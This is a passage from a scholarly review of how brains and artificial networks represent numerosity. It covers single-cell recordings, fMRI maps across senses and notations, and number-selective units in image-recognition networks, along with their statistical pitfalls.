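This matches how people use symbols, since we easily mistake eight dots for nine but rarely mistake an 8 for a 9. Numerals still showed a slight distance effect, which Kutter and colleagues take as a sign that numerals get their meaning from quantities. The effect is weak evidence for that, because people can acquire a distance effect for new symbols from the order in which the symbols appear.

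*Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same group, reports recordings from 801 cells in 17 patients who judged whether numbers from 0 to 9 were odd or even. It found 121 cells tuned to dots, 15 to numerals and five to both, and those five were not significantly more than expected by chance. Only two of the five had the same preferred number in both formats. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues conclude that cells that represent number regardless of format probably don't exist in this region.

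The neurons also represented zero differently in the two formats. Both an empty display and the numeral 0 were treated as the lowest value on a scale, since cells that preferred zero fired more for one than for two. But the activity of the dot cells clearly separated the empty display from one to four dots, whereas the numeral 0 was not set apart from the other numerals in this way. Kutter and colleagues suggest that symbols make zero more like other numbers. They also mention that a study of the magnetic fields produced by large groups of neurons found a code for zero in other parts of the brain that did generalize from empty sets to the numeral.

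### What counts of overlapping cells can show

The number of cells tuned to both kinds of input doesn't support a sharp contrast between the monkey and human studies, although the monkey study is usually cited as evidence for a shared code and the human studies as evidence for separate ones. The last column shows how many cells would be tuned to both if the two kinds of tuning were unrelated.

| Recording | Tuned to sounds or numerals | Tuned to dots | Tuned to both | Expected by chance |
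|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey prefrontal, sounds and dots (232 cells) | 42 | 67 | 25 | 12.1 |
| Monkey parietal, sounds and dots (200 cells) | 20 | 22 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Human medial temporal, numerals and dots, 2018 (585 cells) | 16 | 92 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Human medial temporal, numerals and dots, 2024 (801 cells) | 15 | 121 | 5 | 2.3 |

In every row, the overlap is two to three times what chance would give. The human studies found few cells tuned to both numerals and dots mainly because they found few cells tuned to numerals. More than a third of the 16 numeral cells in the 2018 study were also tuned to dots.

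An overlap of this size is not strong evidence for a shared code either. Kutter and colleagues report that number-selective cells fired more than other cells. Cells that fire a lot give cleaner data and pass any statistical test more easily, so the same active cells may appear in both lists even if their two responses have nothing in common.

The threshold for calling a cell "tuned" produces both false positives and false negatives. At the usual significance level of 1 percent, about six of 585 cells would pass the test for numerals by chance, which may be a third or more of the 16 that passed. For the 2024 study, the same calculation gives eight of the 15 that passed. These false positives would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

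Cells that the test misses have a similar effect. Suppose that 113 of the 232 prefrontal cells in the monkeys were really tuned to both sounds and dots, and none to only one of them. If the test detected the tuning to dots in 60 percent of these cells and, independently, the tuning to sounds in 37 percent, about 67 cells would test positive for dots, 42 for sounds and 25 for both, which matches what Nieder found. The counts cannot rule out this account, although there is no particular reason to believe it.

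A better way to look for hidden overlap is to check whether cells that pass the test for one format show a weaker version of the same preference in the other. Kutter and colleagues did this for the dot cells and the numeral cells and found no significant correlation in either direction. The test has limited power because weak responses are noisy, but the result is the study's best evidence that the two formats are represented separately.

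Because each sum contained a second number, recordings from the same patients also show how much the tuned cells overlap within one format. Of the 45 cells tuned to dots in the second number, 22 had also been tuned to dots in the first, and nine of those 22 kept the same preferred number. So even when the format stays the same, about half of the tuned cells are different a few seconds later. By comparison, an overlap of six in 16 between numerals and dots is not especially low.

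A cell that prefers the same number in both formats is better evidence of a common code than one that responds to both but prefers different numbers. By this measure, the evidence is stronger for sounds and dots than for numerals and dots. In the monkeys' prefrontal cells, preferred numbers for sounds and dots were significantly correlated. In people, preferred numbers for numerals and dots matched in four of six cells in 2018 and two of five in 2024. With a looser criterion that admitted more cells, Kutter and colleagues found ten in the 2024 data that responded to both formats, more than expected by chance, but only two preferred the same number in both, as a shared code requires.

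### Notation-independent codes in people

The medial temporal lobe can carry information that doesn't depend on notation. In *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the recordings from the nine patients, focusing on the moment each patient learned whether to add or subtract. The instruction was either a sign (+ or −) or a German word ("und" or "weniger"). The researchers trained a decoder on the word trials and tested it on the sign trials, then did the reverse.

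In the hippocampus, the decoder identified addition 73 percent of the time and subtraction 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, the figures were 57 percent for addition and 64 percent for subtraction. In the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex, the decoder failed to transfer between words and signs.

This is real cross-decoding, and it worked even though only 3 to 5 percent of individual cells were selective for the operation alone. Counting selective cells would have suggested a much weaker effect. That is a reason to be careful about interpreting the separate cells for dots and numerals, since a decoder trained on one format and tested on the other might detect shared information that the counts missed.

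But the two cases differ. A plus sign and the word "und" are both symbols, and a patient who reads either one prepares to do the same thing. The decoder may have picked up this preparation, which begins after the patient has understood the symbol. The patients also had to use the same number in the same kind of sum whether they saw dots or a numeral, but few cells responded to that number in both formats.

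Most researchers would also look for a common number code in other areas before the medial temporal lobe. Kutter and colleagues themselves think that number information probably reaches the lobe from parietal and frontal areas. Epilepsy patients rarely have electrodes in those areas, but surgeons who remove brain tumours sometimes keep the patient awake and expose large areas of cortex. During such operations, one team placed small grids of electrodes in the parietal cortex and asked patients to match numbers shown as dots or numerals.

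In the one patient whose number cells the researchers describe in detail, some cells were tuned to the number of dots. One fired most for seven and eight dots, and its response to the numerals 7 and 8 was similar but weaker and not statistically significant. A decoder that separated small numbers (2, 3 and 4) from large ones (6, 7 and 8) was 86 percent accurate for dots and 62 percent accurate for numerals, where chance was 50 percent. When the researchers trained it on dots and tested it on numerals, it still worked to some extent, though the weak numeral signal limited its accuracy. These results are some sign of a code shared between formats in human parietal cortex, but they come from one person, and the decoder needs only a general signal for "large" to separate the two groups.

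### Tuned cells, rising cells and the idea of a universal code

Nieder (2025), in *Numerosity coding in the brain*, counts about thirty studies that found neurons tuned to particular numbers in people, monkeys, crows and chicks. He names one exception, a monkey study by Roitman and colleagues in which firing rose or fell steadily with number. Because tuned cells appear even in birds, which don't have the layered cortex of mammals, they may be the natural way for any brain to represent number.

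Birds also have such cells without training on number. In the main association area of the crow's forebrain, about 12 percent of cells encoded number while the birds did a task about colour. The figure was about 11 percent in young chicks that only watched the displays, and 18 to 24 percent in crows trained on number. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collect these figures from earlier studies and warn that differences in method make them hard to compare.

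In Wu and colleagues' own experiment, two pigeons saw one to five dots, waited a second, and then had to peck at a second display if it had the same number of dots or at a purple triangle if it didn't. They were right on about 74 percent of trials. As the pigeons did this, the team recorded from 467 cells in the entopallium, a visual area that sends signals towards the association area where others had found the crows' number neurons.

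The number of dots affected the firing of 191 cells. None was classified as firing most for a number in the middle of the range. In 155 cells, firing broadly rose with the number of dots, and in the other 36 it fell. The cells whose firing fell began to distinguish numbers about 390 milliseconds after the dots appeared, compared with about 190 for those whose firing rose. In some cells, firing changed more like a step, with one level for one and two dots and another for three to five.

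Nieder had proposed in 2017 that the code depends on the task. An animal judging whether two numbers are the same needs to identify each number, which favours tuned cells, whereas an animal judging which is larger only needs a signal that goes up or down. His main example was a study in which monkeys compared the frequency of vibrations on a fingertip with the frequency of sound pulses. Almost half of the task-related cells in one frontal area responded to both, and they coded frequency by raising or lowering their firing rate. Since frequency determines the number of pulses in a fixed time, this looks like a rising code shared between touch and hearing.

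The pigeons don't fit this proposal, because they had to match numbers and still had rising and falling cells. The stage of processing is a better explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the entopallium provides the input for tuned cells at later stages. For example, if one cell fires for three or more dots and another for four or more, a later cell excited by the first and inhibited by the second will fire only for three.

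Tuned cells can also be hard to tell apart from rising or falling cells. If an experiment only goes up to five, a cell that prefers five looks the same as one whose firing keeps rising, and a cell that prefers one looks the same as a falling cell. Wu and colleagues point out this resemblance in their own data. It also matters for the other studies, where cells often preferred numbers at the edge of the tested range. The most common preference was one in the 2012 monkey study, five for dots in the 2018 human study and zero in the 2024 study. Testing a wider range might show that some of the cells counted as evidence for a universal tuned code are rising or falling cells.

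These species mainly share a compressed scale for number. The pigeon cells fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one, as the tuned cells of monkeys and crows do, although other compressed scales fitted nearly as well. Pigeons and monkeys may therefore space numbers similarly using different kinds of cells. The geometry would still differ somewhat. When firing rises with the logarithm of the number, the distance between the activity patterns for one and a larger number keeps growing as the larger number increases. With tuned cells, that distance levels off, because once two numbers activate entirely different cells, their patterns cannot become much more different.

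The pigeon study used only two birds, and each session controlled for only one of density, total area and total perimeter, so a cell could pass the control for area while responding to density. The thirty earlier studies agree, but they are not fully independent, since Nieder is an author of six of the nine that he cites as examples. Researchers who use the same methods and classify cells in the same way will tend to find the same kind of cell, though this is no reason to doubt the data.

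### Whether behaviour depends on number neurons

A cell's firing can vary with number even if the cell plays no part in the animal's judgement. Goffart (2026) makes this argument against the monkey studies in *Epistemological evaluation of evidence for ‘number’ neurons in the parietal cortex* and rejects the claim that parietal cells show an inherited ability to count.

One of Goffart's arguments is that a single cell conveys little. In two typical cells, the preferred number produced only three to six more spikes than neighbouring numbers did over about 600 milliseconds. Goffart asks how the next cell in line could notice these few spikes among the thousands it receives from elsewhere. The same question arises for almost any cortical cell, so it is not a serious problem for number neurons in particular. The usual answer is that later cells pool many inputs and learn which ones to weight.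 The human decoders show that a pool of 92 cells carries enough information to identify the number on most trials, but they do not show that the brain reads it out in this way.

His argument about cause is much stronger. In one experiment, researchers used a drug to silence neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys then chose the display with more red dots in one task and the display with the redder colour in another. Silencing the ventral intraparietal area, where Nieder had found cells tuned to number, affected neither task. Silencing a neighbouring area lowered accuracy by less than 5 percent for number and less than 10 percent for colour. If these areas were specialized for number, accuracy should have fallen more on the number task than on the colour task.

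*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), however, cites a study in which magnetic stimulation of parietal areas made people worse at processing numerosity, and another in which silencing parietal cells in monkeys disrupted behaviour that depended on number. The monkeys in the second study had to keep track of their own movements, and the cells were in a different part of the parietal cortex. So the results are compatible if counting one's own actions depends on one parietal area while comparing sets of dots can rely on others. A null result after silencing one area is also hard to interpret, because prefrontal cortex might be able to support the task on its own.

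Some evidence suggests that the cells in Nieder's cross-modal experiment matter for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, firing for the preferred number during the delay was 26 percent lower in prefrontal cortex and 16 percent lower in parietal cortex. But inattention would also weaken responses and lead to more mistakes, so this evidence is only correlational.

Goffart leaves out of his assessment the prefrontal cells, which provide the best evidence for a code shared between sounds and dots. He does so partly because nobody had tested them by inactivation and partly because their activity depends on earlier learning. As a more direct experiment on the parietal cells whose firing rises with number, he suggests artificially increasing their firing to see whether the monkey overestimates. A similar experiment could test for a shared code in prefrontal cortex. Researchers would identify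 cells by their response to dots, stimulate them while the monkey listens to sounds, and check whether its judgement of how many sounds it heard shifts towards the number that those cells respond to most strongly.

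## Brain imaging of number across senses and notations

The single-neuron recordings covered a few hundred cells each, and in people they were limited to places where surgeons had a medical reason to put electrodes. With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), researchers can look for a common number code across almost the whole brain of a healthy volunteer. However, fMRI measures neural firing only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag several seconds behind local neural activity, and the scanner takes a new picture only about every two seconds.

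Each fMRI picture consists of small cubes called voxels, 1.2 to 2.3 mm wide in the studies below. A 1.75 mm cube of cortex contains on the order of 100,000 neurons, and fMRI gives a single value for all of them. If sharply tuned cells preferring one, two, three, four and five are mixed together in equal proportions, the voxel responds about equally to all five numbers and seems unrelated to number. Tuning is visible only where cells with similar preferences lie close together. In parts of the human cortex they do, and the preferred number changes gradually from one point to the next. Researchers call this arrangement a numerotopic map.

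### Fitting a tuning curve

Jeong, Soch and colleagues (2026), in *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps*, looked for such maps in both sight and hearing. They assumed that the neurons at each point on the cortex respond to n items with strength

r(n) = exp[ −½ ((ln n − ln μ) / σ)² ]

where μ is the preferred number and σ is the width of the tuning curve on a logarithmic scale. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, the response is 1 to two items, 0.72 to three, and 0.38 to either one or four, because one and four both differ from two by a factor of two.

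For every point, the team tried preferred numbers from 0.8 to 5.2 with a wide range of tuning widths. They computed the neural response over time that each combination predicted, then blurred and delayed it to imitate the blood response. They kept the combination that best matched half of the scans and tested it on the other half. A point counted as tuned if its preferred number was between one and five and the model explained at least about 16 percent of the variation in the test scans. The preferred number is usually not a whole number (2.3, for example) because it reflects the mix of cells at that point.

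### Separate maps for dots and beeps

Twelve adults had their brains scanned in a 7-tesla machine, which has a much stronger magnet than a normal hospital scanner and gives a finer picture. In one session they saw one to five dots at once, and in another they heard one to five beeps, each lasting 60 milliseconds and followed by 40 milliseconds of silence. The numbers rose from one to five and fell again, with long blocks of twenty items in between. Participants pressed a button when the dots were white instead of black or the beeps were unusually high, which did not require judging number. They caught 99.7 percent of the white dots and 80.4 percent of the high beeps.

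Jeong and colleagues found responses tuned to number for both dots and beeps. In both senses, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a linear one, and points that responded most strongly to larger numbers had wider tuning curves and took up less of the cortex. But no region was tuned to both dots and beeps. Dots produced six maps in each hemisphere, spread over occipital, temporal, parietal and frontal cortex. Beeps produced two much smaller ones, in the superior temporal cortex, where the brain processes sound, and in the premotor cortex. The premotor map did not appear in a majority of participants.

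Jeong and colleagues call this a common coding scheme. Two different populations of neurons follow the same rule but don't share a code, just as dots and beeps in the two-neuron example had the same geometry but different coordinates. The brain could have arrived at a compressed scale separately for each sense.

Even the evidence for the shared rule is limited, because the team excluded points whose response kept rising or falling across the whole range. Every point that remained was therefore tuned by definition. The study shows that tuned responses exist for both senses, but not that tuning is the main way either sense represents number.

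The beeps also confound number with total duration of sound. Each beep lasts 60 milliseconds, so n beeps contain 60n milliseconds of sound, and ln(60n) = ln 60 + ln n. On a logarithmic scale, a cell tuned to 180 milliseconds of sound therefore has the same curve as a cell tuned to three beeps. Jeong and colleagues leave it to future experiments to vary rate and duration. They found their auditory maps in superior temporal and premotor cortex, which responded to the timing of sounds in earlier work they cite, so the maps may be maps of duration.

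The lack of overlap is evidence against an abstract code, but it is a null result, and Cohen Kadosh and Walsh saw the same weakness in the evidence for one. The signal changed by up to 3 percent for dots but only 0.75 percent for beeps, perhaps partly because the scanner is loud. Weak tuning to beeps in parietal cortex could easily have fallen below the threshold. These participants could also ignore the number, whereas the monkeys whose neurons responded to both sounds and dots had to remember it.

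### Maps for touch

The separation was less clear for touch. In *Topographic maps representing haptic numerosity reveals distinct sensory representations in supramodal networks*, Hofstetter, Cai and colleagues (2021) placed one to seven small plastic spheres in the right hands of seven people, who explored them for three seconds with their eyes closed. In one condition all the spheres were the same size, and in the other their total volume stayed constant. Preferred numbers in the two conditions were significantly correlated in 79 percent of the maps. Five people also repeated the task in a glove with motion sensors, and their fingers didn't move more when there were more spheres.

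Touch produced six maps in each hemisphere, in roughly the same regions as the maps for dots. On average, the two kinds of map shared 34 percent of their area, with wide variation. Within the shared area, the numbers preferred by touch and by sight were weakly correlated on average, well below the correlation between two measurements of dots or between the two sets of spheres. Hofstetter and colleagues concluded that mostly separate neurons for touch and sight lie close together in one network, which may make it easier for them to interact.

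Sharing a brain region is therefore also different from sharing a code. Touch and sight used much the same regions but with poorly matched number preferences, while hearing and sight used different regions with similar tuning curves. This difference may come more from how the items were presented than from the senses themselves. A hand feels all the spheres at once, much as the eye sees all the dots, but beeps come one after another. Neither study can separate the two explanations, because neither included flashes shown one after another.

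### Sense against presentation mode

In *Multifaceted brain representation of numerosity across the senses and presentation formats*, Yang, Fornaciai and colleagues (2025) analyzed scans of 21 people who saw or heard the numbers 2 to 5 as flashes, beeps, dots shown together, numerals and spoken number words. The kind of input changed on every trial, and participants pressed a button whenever the number was the same as on the previous trial.

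In seven regions, a classifier could tell the four numbers apart within each kind of set (flashes, beeps and dots). One region was the visual area V3A, five were in or near the intraparietal sulcus (a long groove in the parietal cortex), and one was in the frontal cortex. The team then trained the classifier on one kind of set and tested it on another, where chance accuracy was 25 percent.

| Trained on one, tested on the other | What changes | Five parietal regions and one frontal | Visual area V3A |
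|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes and beeps | modality | above chance in all six | at chance |
| Flashes and dots together | presentation mode | at chance | at chance |
| Beeps and dots together | both | at chance | at chance |

So the patterns transferred between vision and hearing, but not between sequential and simultaneous visual displays. Behaviour showed a similar split between sequential and simultaneous presentation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain learns this pattern of transfer from experience. We often see and hear the same series of events, such as someone clapping, but a series of events rarely comes with a matching group of objects.

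They also used representational similarity analysis to test whether the patterns for flashes were more like those for dots, which share their modality, or those for beeps, which share their presentation mode. In V3A and at the back of the intraparietal sulcus, modality mattered more. Further forward, the two mattered about equally, and in the most forward parietal region, presentation mode mattered more. This shift is not strong evidence about number, because an area that responded only to rhythm would also have similar patterns for flashes and beeps.

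Cross-decoding is better evidence, but timing could have contributed to it too. Half of the sequences had a fixed total duration, and the other half had items of fixed duration. Yang and colleagues argue that this prevented either duration or rate from identifying the number, especially since they also made the timing irregular. But they combined the two halves when they estimated the pattern for each number. In the combined set, sequences with more items still lasted longer and had a faster rate on average, for both flashes and beeps.

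It is less likely that participants were silently naming the numbers. If they had thought "three" after three flashes and three beeps, they would presumably have thought it after three dots as well, and the classifier should have transferred to dots.

These results are consistent with the separate maps for dots and beeps. That comparison changed both modality and presentation mode, and the classifier here also failed when both changed. More surprisingly, Yang and colleagues could decode beeps in parietal cortex, where Jeong and colleagues found no tuning to them. This may be because Yang and colleagues' participants had to remember each number. A classifier that combines many voxels can also detect differences too weak to appear as tuning at any single point.

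### Dots and digits

Yang and colleagues could not decode numerals anywhere in the brain, and could decode spoken number words only in a small area of the right superior temporal cortex. They therefore had no reliable pattern to compare with dots.

In *Visual number beats abstract numerical magnitude*, Bulthé, De Smedt and Op de Beeck (2015) trained a classifier to distinguish brain responses to one dot from responses to eight dots, then tested it on responses to digits. It classified every digit as "one dot". A digit is a single object on the screen, so the activity seems to have reflected the number of objects seen rather than the number the symbol stands for.

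This is stronger evidence than a failure to decode, because a classifier without usable information would not give the same answer every time. But the classifier had only two possible answers, and a digit resembles one dot more than it resembles eight dots in other ways too, such as being a single compact shape. The result shows that a digit's meaning did not dominate the pattern, though it could still have contributed a weaker signal.

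Cai, Hofstetter and Dumoulin (2023), in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*, used 0 instead of 20 as the baseline for digits because the brain might treat 20 as two objects. They first located the maps for dots in seven people, then showed the same people the digits 1 to 7 and asked them to press a button whenever the number went up by one.

Of the six maps, only the one where the temporal and occipital lobes meet responded to the digits. In the left hemisphere, its response also seemed tuned to particular digits. The evidence is slight, since a tuning curve predicted the response better than a simple on-off model at only 56 percent of points. The preferred digit and the preferred number of dots were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.10. Cai and colleagues concluded that separate groups of neurons within this map respond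 to dots and digits. The tasks may also have contributed to the difference, because participants judged colour when shown dots and number when shown digits.

The brain may represent dots and digits more similarly in childhood. *Cortical representations of numbers and nonsymbolic quantities expand and segregate in children*, a 2023 study of children aged 5 to 8, reports that in 5-year-olds a classifier transferred between dots and digits in part of the parietal cortex, but did not transfer between dots and letters anywhere. The design could not show whether the shared pattern depended on the distance between numbers, so the pattern may have reflected numbers in general rather than particular ones. If the two formats separate at later ages, that would fit the idea that children first learn digits through quantities and then use them more independently of quantities.

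### One map for integers and fractions

The best imaging evidence for a common code comes from comparing two kinds of written number, integers and fractions. In *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (Valério, Debray and colleagues, 2026), twenty people saw the integers 0 to 5 mixed with six fractions from 1/4 to 5/2 and judged whether each number was larger or smaller than the one before. The 7-tesla scans had voxels 1.2 mm wide, with about a third the volume of the voxels in the studies of dots, beeps and digits.

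Valério and colleagues found a map in each hemisphere, at the front of the intraparietal sulcus and in the cortex next to it. Voxels' preferred integers and preferred fractions correlated at 0.69 there, compared with 0.28 in the intraparietal sulcus as a whole and 0.09 across all the areas that respond to mathematics. If the team chose this region because its integer and fraction maps looked alike, 0.69 is too high.

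*Rational numbers*, a 2026 review of imaging studies, found that fractions and natural numbers produce different activity in several areas, including the intraparietal sulcus. This is compatible with a shared map, because a region can represent the kind of number along one direction and its size along another, as some of the monkey cells did with modality and number. Valério and colleagues also found that the largest difference in activity was between fractions and integers, while the second largest ordered both by size.

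However, the task may have created the shared map, because participants had to compare fractions with integers, which encourages them to put both on one scale. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the analysis used only trials where a number followed another of the same kind, although the two kinds were still mixed within each session. Valério and colleagues think the task probably strengthens a scale that educated adults already have, but they accept that it could create one. They propose testing this by presenting integers and fractions in separate runs, where the maps might no longer match.

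The required judgement is another possible explanation. Since every number followed every other number equally often, 0 was always the smaller of the two and 5 always the larger. For the numbers in between, the answer was "larger" steadily more often as the number increased, from one trial in eleven for 1/4 to eight in eleven for 5/2. An area that responded to the judgement "larger" would therefore put fractions and integers in the same order. The team swapped the buttons between runs, which rules out finger movement as the explanation but not the judgement. Voxels that prefer a number in the middle of the range are harder to explain this way.

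The study included only written symbols, so its evidence for a code shared by "2" and "5/2" is of little help in judging whether "2" shares a code with two dots.

### Separate codes or a common code too fine to see

One interpretation of these results is that the brain has several number codes that interact. The maps for dots, beeps and spheres differ in position or in preferred numbers, flashes don't transfer to dots, and responses to digits look like responses to single objects. In recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, mostly different cells responded to dots and numerals, which supports separate codes for these two formats.

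The other reading is that some neurons do share a code, but fMRI averages them with too many others. About 11 percent of the recorded cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex were tuned to both sounds and dots. If 10,000 of the 100,000 neurons in a voxel were tuned to both, with preferences from one to five scattered at random, about 2,000 would prefer each number, give or take 40. The voxel would then respond almost equally to every number, and fitting a tuning model would reveal no tuning.

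A classifier might still detect these small imbalances by combining many voxels. If the same neurons responded to dots and beeps, the imbalances would be the same for both, so cross-decoding should work with enough data. The failure of cross-decoding between flashes and dots is therefore some evidence against a large shared population of neurons, but only weak evidence against a small one. Yang and colleagues add that a shared code might exist only briefly, after the last item arrives, and fMRI is too slow to isolate that moment.

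Averaging can also make separate codes look shared. If neurons that prefer three flashes lie next to neurons that prefer three beeps, both groups raise the signal in the same voxels. A classifier trained on flashes would then also decode beeps, even though no neuron responded to both. The successful cross-decoding therefore shows that the two codes are aligned at the scale of voxels, but not that they use the same cells.

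Electrodes inside the brain avoid the slow blood response that fMRI measures, but their signals can still average the activity of many neurons. Rockhill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition using stereotactic electroencephalography*, recorded from thirteen epilepsy patients who received the numbers one to nine as numerals, dots, beeps and spoken words. Most of the signal at each electrode contact comes from tissue within a centimetre, which can include far more neurons than an fMRI voxel.

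Of 2,567 contacts, 74 responded to all four kinds of input, compared with about five expected if the four responses were unrelated. This overlap is not strong evidence for a common code, because the classifier only had to distinguish the presentation of a number from the pause between trials, not identify the number. Rockhill and colleagues also included no letters, ordinary words or other sounds for comparison, so a contact that responded to anything the patient noticed would have met the same criterion.

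Adaptation could help to distinguish the two readings even with fMRI, because neurons usually respond less to a repeated stimulus. If hearing three beeps reduces the response to three flashes more than the response to five flashes, some of the same neurons probably respond to both the beeps and the flashes, even if they are scattered among many others. Valério and colleagues describe an earlier adaptation experiment by Jacob and Nieder, in which people saw one fraction repeatedly and then a new one. The response at the front of the intraparietal sulcus recovered when the new fraction appeared, and it recovered more when the two fractions were further apart in value. This happened whether the new fraction was written in digits or in words such as "one-half". This is good evidence for a code shared between notations, though the reduced response could originate elsewhere and reach the area through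 its inputs.

The same design could test beeps against flashes, flashes against dots, and dots against numerals, with duration and rate controlled separately. Recording from single cells in the human parietal cortex would be a more direct test, provided that researchers tested every cell with all of these inputs and didn't ask patients to compare them. If individual cells kept the same preferred number for all of them, the separate-codes reading would be wrong, at least for that area. If neighbouring cells each responded to only one kind of input, the alignment that Yang and colleagues found would be due to how separate codes are arranged.

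## Units that respond to numerosity in image-recognition networks

Researchers can measure the exact response of every unit in an artificial network, whereas brain measurements capture either a few neurons or an average over thousands. They can also choose what the network learns from, or test it before training. Since animals without training on number have number neurons, image networks are a good place to study how such cells could arise.

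Most of these experiments use convolutional networks. The early layers apply the same small filters to every part of an image, and later layers combine the results over larger areas. To look for number units, researchers show the network images of dots and test each unit in turn. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, used 16 numbers from 1 to 30 in three sets of images:

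| Set | Constant across numbers | Free to vary with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | average size of a dot | total area, density |
| Area and density control | total area, average distance between dots | size of a dot |
| Shape control | outline around the whole group (above four items) | density |

Each set had seven images for each number, for a total of 336 images. Nasr and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on each unit to test whether its response depended on the number, the image set, or a combination of the two. They counted a unit as number-selective if number had a significant effect at the 1 percent level and neither the image set nor the combination did. They then plotted each selected unit's tuning curve and took the number at its peak as the unit's preferred number.

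### Networks that never learned to count

The first influential result came from a generative network, which learns to reconstruct its input without labels. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes how Stoianov and Zorzi trained one in 2012 on 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects. Some units came to respond to number and others to size. The responses of the number units changed steadily as the number increased instead of peaking at a preferred number, as Roitman and colleagues had found in monkey parietal cells. According to *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks*, a linear readout of the top layer could compare numbers with the same pattern of errors as people and animals.

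However, every training image showed a set of objects, so number was one of the main things the network had to capture to reconstruct them. Nasr and colleagues avoided this by training a network to recognise objects in about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories. It named the right category for 49.9 percent of new photographs, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. They then showed the network the dots.

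Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6 percent) passed the test. Their tuning curves widened as the preferred number increased and had nearly constant width on a logarithmic scale, although two milder forms of compression fitted about as well. A small additional network, trained to judge from these units alone whether two images had the same number of dots, was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 9 percent lower than when it was right, a drop similar to that seen in monkey neurons.

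Nasr and colleagues reported that almost none of the units simply rose or fell with number, but this depends partly on their definition. They counted a unit as rising or falling only if it preferred 1 or 30 and a straight line explained more than half of the variation in its tuning curve. About a third of the 3,601 units met the first condition. A response proportional to 1/n falls at every step, but a straight line explains only 46 percent of its variation over the numbers they used, so they would count such a unit as tuned to 1.

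### Tuned units from random weights

In 2021, Kim and colleagues at KAIST in Korea found units tuned to numerosity in untrained networks. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an earlier abstract from the same team, describes randomly shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained copy of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network. Shuffling destroys what the filters have learned but keeps the same mix of large and small weights. Other researchers later found tuned units in networks with newly drawn random weights, so the units are not a remnant of training.

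KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) reports that units tuned to number let the network compare numbers even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer. It traces this tuning to earlier units whose responses rose or fell as number increased.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the response of one early unit rises as √n and that of another falls as 10 − n. A unit in the next layer gives the first a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 1, adds them, subtracts 13, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

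r(n) = max(0, 4√n + (10 − n) − 13)

The output is 0 for one dot, 0.66 for two, 0.93 for three, 1 for four, 0.94 for five, and 0 again for nine. The unit is tuned to four, although neither of its inputs is tuned to any number. If the weight on the rising unit is w, the peak is at n = (w/2)², so a weight of 6 moves it to nine. A layer with thousands of random weights will contain many such combinations. The two inputs need differently shaped curves. If the second fell as 10 − √n, any weighted sum of the two would only rise, only fall or stay flat.

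### What the selection test picks out

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. With seven images for each number in each set, 9.6 percent of units had passed. With 20 images, about 2 percent passed, and with 80 images none did. In an untrained network, 12.8 percent passed at first, and this share also fell rapidly with more images. They concluded that the number units were an artefact of using too few images.

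Chance alone doesn't explain this pattern well. If the units responded at random, about 1 percent would pass regardless of the number of images, but 9.6 percent passed with a few images and none passed with many. A better explanation is that a unit passes only if the test shows no effect of the image set, and small effects are hard to detect with few images. With more images, a unit can fail because it responds slightly more to triangles than to circles, for example. The fall to zero suggests that no unit responds to number alone, but many could still respond mainly to number. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's objection to the brain studies applies here too, because part of the evidence is a null result.

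Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, show that the test can miss much of what a network has learned about number. They trained networks to recognise objects, to classify number, or to do both, using computer-generated images of everyday items such as bottles and donuts. With 1,000 test images per number, 0.39 percent of units passed in the object network, 0.19 percent in the network that learned both tasks, and 0.05 percent in the number network. All three are below the 1 percent that random responses would give. Yet the number network, with only 19 passing units, classified number far better than chance, even for objects it had not seen in training.

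In *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong, Noei and Karami (2024) kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that number-detector units were not critical to how the network as a whole represented number. These networks seem to represent number mostly in patterns across many units that also respond to other things, so the percentage of units tuned to number is a poor measure of how well a network represents it.

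### Contrast energy as a rival explanation

Number units might respond to the overall contrast in an image, a much simpler property than number. Each extra dot adds boundaries between light and dark, which increases the contrast. Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, measured this by breaking dot images down into waves of brightness, from coarse to fine and at every orientation, and adding up their strength. This total, the contrast energy, grew roughly as n^0.47, where n is the number of dots, so doubling n increased it by about 38 percent.

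Dot size hardly mattered, because a larger dot concentrates its energy in a narrower range of coarse waves but has more energy at each one, and the two effects cancel. Spacing made only a small difference.

This is a serious problem for the standard controls, because they hold total area or density constant but not contrast energy. The response of a unit that measured only contrast energy would change with number in nearly the same way in all three of Nasr and colleagues' sets, so the unit could pass their test. Even a unit tuned to a middle number could be responding to contrast energy. In the example above, the output depends only on √n and its square, n. If √n stands for contrast energy, the unit that prefers four dots is tuned to a certain amount of contrast energy rather than to number.

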